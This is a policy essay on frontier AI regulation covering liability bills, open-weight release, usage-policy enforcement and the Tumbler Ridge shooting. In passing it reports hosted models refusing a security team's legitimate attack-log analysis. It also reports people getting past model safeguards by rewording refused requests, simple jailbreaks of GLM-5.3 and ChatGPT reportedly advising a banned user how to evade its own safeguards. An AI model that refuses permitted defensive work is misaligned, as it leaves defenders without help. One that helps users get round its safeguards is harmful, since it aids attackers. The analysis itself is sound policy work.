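In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy argued that developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are in wide use. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

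The FRONTIER Act interferes least with developers. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support. In the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organisations and have 180 days to write the main rules (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A verification organisation would then judge whether a large developer's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the developer was following it (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best*). The Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including one it used only internally (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*).

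The July version would have stopped states from passing certain new laws on these subjects. In November, Trahan made the federal rules a minimum and added recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors, as a category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards.

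The Foundation for American Innovation considers this flexibility a strength, because Congress would not write technical details into law that soon go out of date, and the Commerce Department would step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. The point about technical details is a good one, but relying on emergency intervention puts a heavy burden on the regulator. A licence requires the developer to make its case before release, whereas with only an emergency power, officials have to notice the danger themselves and act quickly, when the company has already told its customers when the model will arrive.

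Some in the industry object to outside inspection of any kind. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. Drug companies give their formulas to the FDA, so this risk is a reason for strict confidentiality but hardly a reason to have no audits.

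### Strict liability and negligence

In most injury lawsuits, the injured person has to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the injured person only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the injury. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places has to compensate anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. Weil, a law professor, adds the example of blasting with dynamite in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous" because they are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people are careful. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category.

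The choice between negligence and strict liability could affect release dates. Under negligence, a developer that tests as much as its careful competitors has a good defence, and victims bear the losses from any harm that still occurs. Under strict liability, the developer pays for those losses too, so it has a reason to consider another month of testing even if no court would have required it.

Negligence is also hard to prove against an AI company, because a victim who cannot see the company's tests can hardly show that they were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a template for state legislatures, points out that developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) likewise found that many laboratories reveal too little about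 their safety measures and testing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, went further in a second template, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several of these developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the whole sum from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would also override terms of use that limit liability or require arbitration, and void any clause that makes a customer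 cover the developer's losses.

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Trahan has drafted a separate CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would hold developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

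By contrast, OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over large-scale harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. It defines such harm in nearly the same way as the previous bill, also starting at 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage.

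Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they choose to be certified by a private body under government oversight. Certification would then replace part of the threat of lawsuits, so the strength of this safeguard would depend on how demanding the certifiers were.

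### What a four-week delay is worth

Liability would slow a release if the delay cost the developer less than it saved in expected damages. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a developer can release a model today or spend four more weeks on its safeguards. Each week of delay costs it $2 million, for a total of $8 million. The extra work cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%, which lowers the expected harm from $20 million to $10 million, a saving of $10 million.

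Delay would prevent $10 million of harm and cost the developer $8 million, but the developer cares only about the share of the harm it would have to pay for. If that share is *s*, delay saves the developer *s* × $10 million. This exceeds the $8 million cost only if the developer would have to pay for more than 80% of the harm.

Terms of use can easily push the developer's share below that level. Suppose 300 business customers would lose $1 million each, and people who never agreed to any terms would lose the other $700 million. Without terms, a strictly liable developer would bear the full loss and would wait. If its terms cap liability at $50,000 per customer and courts enforce the cap, the customers can recover only $15 million in total, and the developer's share drops to 71.5%. Waiting then saves it $7.15 million, which is less than the $8 million cost, so it releases the model today.

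If an indemnity also makes the customers cover $200 million of the other victims' claims, the developer's share of the loss falls again, to 51.5%, and waiting saves it only $5.15 million. Only the contract has changed, not the model or the danger. The Future of Life Institute's second bill would cancel both clauses, but only for harm that counts as catastrophic. A loss of exactly $1 billion would fall just short if it were all property damage and disrupted no critical infrastructure.

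Negligence could in theory lead to the same decision as strict liability. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Here the delay would cost $8 million and prevent $10 million in expected harm, so skipping it would be careless. But a victim would need the developer's risk estimates to show this. The victim would also have trouble proving causation, because courts normally ask whether the failure more likely than not caused the injury. The delay would only have halved the risk, so once the harm has happened, there is an even chance that it would have happened anyway, which falls just short of that standard.

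The calculation also shows a weakness of strict liability, which is that it depends on what the developer believes. If optimistic staff think the extra work would cut the risk only from 2% to 1.3%, waiting saves $7 million and the company goes ahead, even though it would bear the whole loss. An outside body could make its own estimate.

The other weakness is that liability can make a developer too cautious. A strictly liable company pays for all the harm from a release but does not receive all the benefit, because many users value a model at more than they pay for it. In the example, the four-week delay produces a net gain of $2 million if users lose nothing by waiting. If they would lose $5 million, the delay produces a net loss of $3 million, but the developer would still wait.

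### Open-weight models and small firms

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer limit the harm the model does. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would remain strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions modified by others. Safeguards are well known to be cheap to remove, so a court might find most misuse foreseeable. Few companies would accept that risk for a model they give away.

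Some supporters of tighter rules, such as the Institute for Law & AI, concede that regulating models with hazardous abilities could substantially inhibit open-source development, but argue that the danger justifies it. This argument is persuasive for a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, but less so for one that merely might be dangerous, because open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and examine it without the developer's permission.

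Small firms would escape most of the direct burden. The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a scale that only the largest companies can afford, and it exempts independent businesses that build on their models. But many of those businesses rely on open-weight models and would have fewer to choose from. Kahn notes that liability could also push AI companies to move into their customers' markets. A company that has to pay for what customers do with its model may well prefer to sell the finished service itself.

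Toh and Jain point out that computing power becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. A small firm might eventually build a dangerous model below the threshold, and strict liability would not apply. Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it has. A firm worth $100 million would bear at most 10% of the $1 billion loss in the example, so four weeks of extra safety work would be worth only $1 million to it. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, as with cars, but the institute's bill does not require any. The bill would also have little effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, and Americans could go on downloading its open-weight models.

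## The case for early and open release

Outside approval and strict liability would both tend to make developers hold models back for longer. Many developers of open-weight models, along with some researchers and security writers, think that holding back is often the greater mistake. Their main joint statement, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), urges American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Microsoft counts more than 270 companies and organisations among the signatories.

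Many of the signatories have money at stake. None of the first 25 sold access to a leading closed model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026), and wider use of open-weight models helps Nvidia sell chips (Shepard, 2026). But OpenAI, which does sell such access, signed soon afterwards, and other supporters have no product to protect. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who builds open models himself, lists commercial interest as a motive alongside scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and the conviction that nobody should control such an important technology.

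### What people lose when a model is withheld

One argument is that outsiders find faults the developer misses. OpenAI forbids users from bypassing its safeguards without its support, but a researcher who has downloaded a model can try to break its safeguards without asking anyone. Some research also requires the weights, because the researcher has to look inside the model or alter it. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which does not advocate unrestricted release, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety work depends on open weights.

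The letter compares open weights with open-source software, where strangers have found and repaired faults for decades. The comparison is only partly right, because users of ordinary software remove a fault by installing the repair, but a criminal who has downloaded a flawed model can keep the flawed copy. Outside scrutiny of open weights therefore improves the next model more than the one already released.

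People who protect computer systems also need tools as good as the attackers'. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's response team investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models. The team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It tried commercial models, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running the model on its own machines also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

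This is one incident, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate defenders or how long it takes to get an exception. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model of one's own ready for work the hosted models reject. Z.ai went further when it announced the next version, GLM-5.3, in August. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", in a post quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

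Withholding also lets a few companies decide who may use the best models. The letter warns of single points of failure, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), because everyone who depends on one closed model is stuck if it fails or disappears. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government restrictions. He considers that concern reasonable after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for a time in June.

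Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with models they own. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. These are good reasons to protect small open models, but few people propose withholding them. The most capable open models are harder to run. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3 model, so a village clinic may legally download it but cannot run it.

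The remaining argument is that withholding a model fails anyway, because rivals soon publish one as good. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to put less effort into export bans and compulsory guardrails and more into securing computer systems. Whether he is right depends largely on how soon rivals publish comparable models.

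### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open-weight model on a general index of ability. For Kimi, that closed model was Claude Fable 5.1. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

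Other estimates are mostly longer. *Open-weight models*, a running series by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap seems wider in hacking. AISI measured four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported a longer gap for Epoch AI in October. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can train towards questions they have seen.

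All these figures count from the day the public can use the closed model, but a policy of withholding should be judged from the day the developer has the model, which may be much earlier. The best evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to chosen organisations. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, judged that open-weight models with similar abilities had arrived.

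Uren is right that one company withholding a model will not keep an ability out of circulation for long, at least in hacking. But rivals might take longer to catch up if developers withheld more. One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, and a rival cannot easily do that with a model it cannot use.

### Who does withholding delay?

Commey's 2026 welfare model divides people into three groups to determine whom a delay affects. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a withheld AI model, copy it through distillation or find a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and mostly use whatever is public. Defenders are a large, scattered population, from software volunteers to hospitals.

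In Commey's model, the wait for a substitute is random, with the same chance of success at every moment. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the probability that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 1.43 years.

After one year of withholding, an adversary would have a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. The main analytical result is that if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, and the model is equally useful to both, withholding gives adversaries a longer period of use than defenders, and release adds more to defenders' expected abilities than to adversaries'.

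But an opportunistic criminal who had almost no chance of getting a substitute gains nearly the full 100 points. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is better. The model compares policies by adding up the benefits of access and subtracting the harm from the gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities, the harm from opportunistic misuse, and a one-time penalty for releasing weights that nobody can recall. Commey assumes that safeguards on open weights deter many opportunists but that sophisticated adversaries remove them.

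| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of 2,048 test settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow. It ranked first in 2.5% of the settings with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It ranked first in 25.3% of the settings where adversaries were slowest relative to defenders in finding substitutes, and 12.9% of those where they were fastest. Open weights with safeguards did best where many independent defenders could turn access into protection.

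If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding one takes nothing from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding is then justified only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or permanent damage to outweigh that loss.

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, so none of the percentages is the probability that a policy is right. The results also depend heavily on those inputs. Controlled access won in 7.7% of the settings when the inputs varied over a narrow range and in 32.3% when they varied over a wide one. In the baseline, the best head start for chosen defenders was 1.72 years, but that figure is not a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allowed.

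The model also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently. In practice, a rival's open-weight release reaches every group on the same day, including the opportunists, who in the model have hardly any other way to get a substitute. This weakens the case for permanent control, because control by one company would hold the opportunists back for months rather than indefinitely. It also weakens the claim that withholding favours sophisticated adversaries. If everyone waits about equally long, what defenders do with the time matters more.

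### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot take back weights it has released. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", and the July letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The licence may not forbid misuse either. GLM-5.2's licence, for example, lets anyone use, modify and resell the model.

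The safeguards on recent open-weight models have been weak even before anyone tried to remove them. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for a competitor, but AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, it usually complied after a few more requests.

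Supporters of openness can hardly separate the risk of misuse from the benefits they describe. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because it did not refuse to handle attack commands, and criminals like it for the same reason. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that within days of the model's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could misuse it.

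Uren replies that guardrails on closed models do not achieve much either. He describes a hacker of modest skill who used the hosted models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help him break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations. The hacker claimed to be running an authorised security test and reworded requests that the models refused. The case is strong evidence against relying on refusals, since an attack can look identical to an authorised test. It is weaker evidence against hosted access, because a company that learns of the abuse can still close the account and improve its filters.

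Because a release can't be undone, a developer has good reason to wait when the possible harm is catastrophic and the developer is unsure. That reason is weaker if an equivalent model is about to appear anyway. Z.ai waited only briefly, spending two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Whether a few months are enough

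AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Anthropic's head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a vulnerability remains dangerous until the repair reaches the people who use the software.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender puts protection in place in time. The chance is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)), where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With the baseline values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a three-month head start gives a 42% chance and a six-month one gives 60%. For a slower organisation that needs two years on average, three months gives only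 about a 10% chance. These inputs are illustrative too, but the results suggest that a head start of some months could protect a well-run software company and do very little for a hospital with old equipment.

Published security fixes can even help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built web pages that could steal a file from any visitor. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including early tests and building a realistic environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed.

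The experiment partly supports both sides. It shows how much damage someone with little money could do with an open-weight model, but the researchers also found a previously unknown flaw in Firefox and reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to deploy and delivering them faster, and defenders who can do this benefit more from a head start.

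Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and thinks attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument works well for software, where one repair can protect every user who installs it. It is much less convincing for biology, where a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. A 93-day lag would end long before most people received the vaccine.

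## Whether usage policies prevent misuse

A usage policy prevents misuse almost entirely through enforcement. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but only while it hosts the model itself. The list of forbidden uses may deter a law-abiding customer, but someone who already intends to commit a crime is unlikely to stop because a contract forbids it too.

### From a flagged message to the police

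Enforcement usually starts with software. Developers train a model to refuse many of the requests their policies forbid, and some add a classifier, a separate program that checks users' messages and the model's answers for signs of forbidden use. The classifier can block an answer or flag the conversation for staff. If staff find a violation, they can warn the user, limit how many requests they can send, or ban the account. In the most serious cases, staff may also go to the police. OpenAI does so when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to a company statement quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

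| Step | Can it come before the harm? | What remains once someone runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Yes, if the request looks harmful | The refusal training, until someone removes it |
| Software flags the conversation | Yes | Nothing |
| Staff review it | Only if the harm takes longer than the review | Nothing |
| Warning or limit on use | Only if the harm takes longer than the review | Nothing |
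| Account ban | Only if the harm takes longer than the review | Nothing |
| Report to the police | Only if the user is still preparing | Nothing, unless someone else notices |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can run filters and ban customers, but anyone it bans can download the weights.

How well a usage policy prevents misuse of a hosted model depends largely on how long the harm takes to prepare. A scammer who needs one convincing email has it within seconds, so a ban the next day protects only later victims. Someone who discusses an attack with the model for months gives the developer many chances to notice.

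Some forbidden uses are also nearly impossible to detect from the text. A phishing email, written to trick someone into handing over a password, can look identical to a harmless one (Henderson and Lemley, 2025, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). In other cases developers had not tried to stop the forbidden use. Some companies' terms ruled out professional advice, but Henderson and Lemley found that the models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice. Tighter monitoring would catch more violations, but only if companies examined more of their customers' private conversations.

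### What developers forbid and what they disclose

The most detailed comparison of usage policies is *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024). It covers the policies of 30 developers, 12 of whom published the weights of their main models. Klyman went through each policy line by line and found 127 distinct kinds of forbidden use in all.

The developers agreed on some restrictions. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and harm to children in 21. But weapons and surveillance each appeared explicitly in only seven. Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions, OpenAI's had 46, and that of Writer, a smaller company, had 14.

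These counts are a poor measure of safety. Klyman counted a restriction only if its wording was nearly identical to his category's, and many policies also had a general ban on illegal uses, which would cover much of what they did not name. The counts also don't measure enforcement, and a company that enforces 14 restrictions may well prevent more harm than one that ignores its 69.

Outsiders could seldom tell which kind of company they were dealing with. The web version of Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* draws on a 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. These figures are now three years old. To judge a policy, an outsider would need to know how many accounts the developer bans, how long those users had been active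 before the ban, how many return under another name, and how many had done nothing wrong.

According to Klyman, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce those policies. China's 2023 rules go further by requiring providers to act against illegal use, for example by warning users or suspending the service.

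A developer's published policy may not apply to an important customer. Klyman points out that a weapons manufacturer could negotiate a private contract with more permissive terms, and the public would still believe that the developer forbids such work. A company that strictly enforced every rule would also ban people who look for faults in its safeguards, since none of seven major developers in a study he cites gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

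Klyman thinks that restrictions can discourage misuse even without enforcement, because most users are not bad actors and will follow a clear rule. This is plausible for a business that has lawyers and a reputation to lose. An insurance company that sees a ban on using a model for surveillance will probably look for another way to investigate claims, or at least ask permission. The claim is much less plausible for the people developers most want to stop.

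### Whether a court would enforce the terms

A developer could in principle sue a user who ignores its usage policy. Henderson and Lemley found that, as of early 2025, no developer had tried to enforce such terms by asking a court for money or an order to stop. They suspect the developers had good reason not to, because the legal basis is doubtful.

One argument that usage policies are hard to enforce starts with copyright. A software licence normally works because the seller owns the copyright in the program, so the buyer needs permission to copy it and the seller can attach conditions to that permission. But a model's weights are numbers produced by a training process, and a court may well regard them as purely functional and therefore outside copyright. The developer probably doesn't own the model's answers either, and most companies don't claim to. If nobody needs the developer's permission,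 the conditions attached to it have little force.

A developer could rely on contract law instead, since the user accepted the terms, but Henderson and Lemley see two difficulties. Some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law allows people to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user posts a model's answers online, a stranger who uses them to train another model has not breached the terms.

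Henderson and Lemley think courts are least likely to enforce bans on competing with the developer. They give bans on harmful uses a somewhat better chance, but still expect many of the licences on open-weight models to be unenforceable.

Almost all licences for Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download, contain terms that would prohibit making fake sexual images of real people. Many people made them anyway. This would have been an obvious test case for enforcing the terms, but Henderson and Lemley knew of no private lawsuit against any of those users. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but under California's law on unfair business practices rather than the licences.

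Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, and they are uneasy about companies creating legal duties by posting them on a web page. California has partly combined legislation with licence terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to include a licence term that protects hidden labels in AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the labels must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The act also requires the licensee to stop using the system, so that duty does not depend on whether a court would enforce the licence.

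The doubts about enforceability matter less for hosted models than for open-weight ones. OpenAI, for example, can close an account without a court order. A lawsuit would also come after the violation, and the threat of one would do little more to deter someone who already risks prison. The developer of an open-weight model has no account to close and can rely only on the licence.

### Looking for 10,000 people among a billion

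Even a developer with full control over its service has to find dangerous users before it can stop them. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 10,000 of them are planning violence. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of those 10,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

The filter flags 9,000 of the planners. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990,000 users, or about one million people. The chance that a flagged user is really planning violence is therefore

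9,000 / (9,000 + 999,990) ≈ 0.9%.

About 111 of every 112 users the filter flags are harmless, even though it correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users. Many of those wrongly flagged might be novelists, worried parents or players of violent games. If the developer cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.01%, the filter would still wrongly flag about 100,000 users, and only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

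A developer could have people check the flags. At ten minutes each, this would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 93 full-time staff. The reading would be unpleasant, but a large developer could afford the staff. It is harder to decide how sure the reviewers should be before they call the police.

Suppose reviewers using a lenient standard report 80% of the planners they see and 2% of the harmless users. Under a strict standard, they report 30% of the planners and 0.1% of the harmless users.

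| Group | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the filter | 9,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Reported under the lenient standard | 7,200 | about 20,000 | 26% |
| Reported under the strict standard | 2,700 | about 1,000 | 73% |

Under the lenient standard, reviewers report about 20,000 harmless people to the police. Under the strict one, they report almost none of those people, but 7,300 of the 10,000 planners go unreported, including the 1,000 whom the filter never flagged. Better reviewers would improve both results, but any given team can report more planners only by reporting more innocent people.

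How much evidence of misuse a developer needs also depends on how it plans to respond. If the model wrongly refuses to help a novelist with a scene, the novelist loses a few minutes. A wrongly banned user may lose months of saved work, and a mistaken report could lead to a dangerous visit from armed police. A developer can therefore reasonably refuse a request on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence before it reports anyone.

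The example makes the filter look better than it would in practice, because it counts each person once. If the filter instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, someone who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A useful system has to consider a user's whole history, which again means looking at more private conversations.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

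On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her from ChatGPT, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school.

The first steps of enforcement seem to have worked. According to one of the lawsuits that Bond describes, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI staff reviewed and closed it. They also discussed whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company decided not to. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

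Accounts differ on how OpenAI decided not to alert the police. In September 2026 the province of British Columbia sued the company in a federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Survivors of the shooting allege in separate lawsuits that public relations staff overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that political and public relations concerns played no part, and that the executive whom the survivors blame was not involved. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police, but the company denies that the law required it.

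OpenAI's published standard, which requires a threat to be both credible and imminent, may help explain the decision if the company applied something like it in 2025. If someone describes an attack eight months before carrying it out, the threat might seem credible but hardly imminent. Requiring imminence protects harmless users from the police, as the strict standard does in the example above, but it also rules out many of the cases in which the police would have the most time to act.

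The ban achieved little, because the user could open another account. OpenAI defended the model's behaviour in a court filing summarised by IT之家, stating that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. After an update in autumn 2025, she complained about the new version and wrote that she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

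These figures are less reassuring than OpenAI presumably intends. They leave out how many harmful requests the model answered, and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its own safeguards. OpenAI had closed her first account in June, so the autumn refusals presumably came on the second one. ChatGPT was apparently refusing repeated requests from someone OpenAI had already banned, and no staff member noticed who she was. Her use may have dropped because the refusals worked, or only because she took her questions outside OpenAI's service, where the company cannot enforce its policy.

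No one can know whether a phone call to the police would have prevented the shooting. The province claims that it could have, but that depends on what the police would have found and what the law would have let them do. One case also can't show how well OpenAI's enforcement works in general. If a ban or a report to the police has stopped other attacks, the public may never have heard of them. Even in this case, OpenAI refused to give the province the conversations and asked the court to keep them sealed, but the judge ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

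The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants Canada to set national thresholds for when AI companies must report serious risks. Companies that earn money from users would then no longer choose the standard themselves. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, similarly complained to Bond that the only people who examine these safety systems also profit from them. But the threshold would need careful wording. If the law required companies to report every automated flag, the police in the example above would receive about a million reports, and the 9,000 that mattered would be very hard to find.

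### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon

OpenAI could at least monitor what its user was doing, but when Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military, it gave up that ability and relied on the contract.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the public version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department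 is using it.

The department's usage policy was looser than the public one, much as Klyman had suspected such contracts were. Its permitted uses included the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

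In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Officials objected to a private company having a veto over military decisions. They were especially unhappy with a suggestion, which the department says was made at a December meeting, that it would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception.

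The department's objection has some merit, since few people would want a software company to approve operations by telephone during a war. But the word "lawful" gives little protection where, as Anthropic argued, the law has not caught up with the technology. It also lets the government judge the legality of its own operations, at least until someone can challenge them in court.

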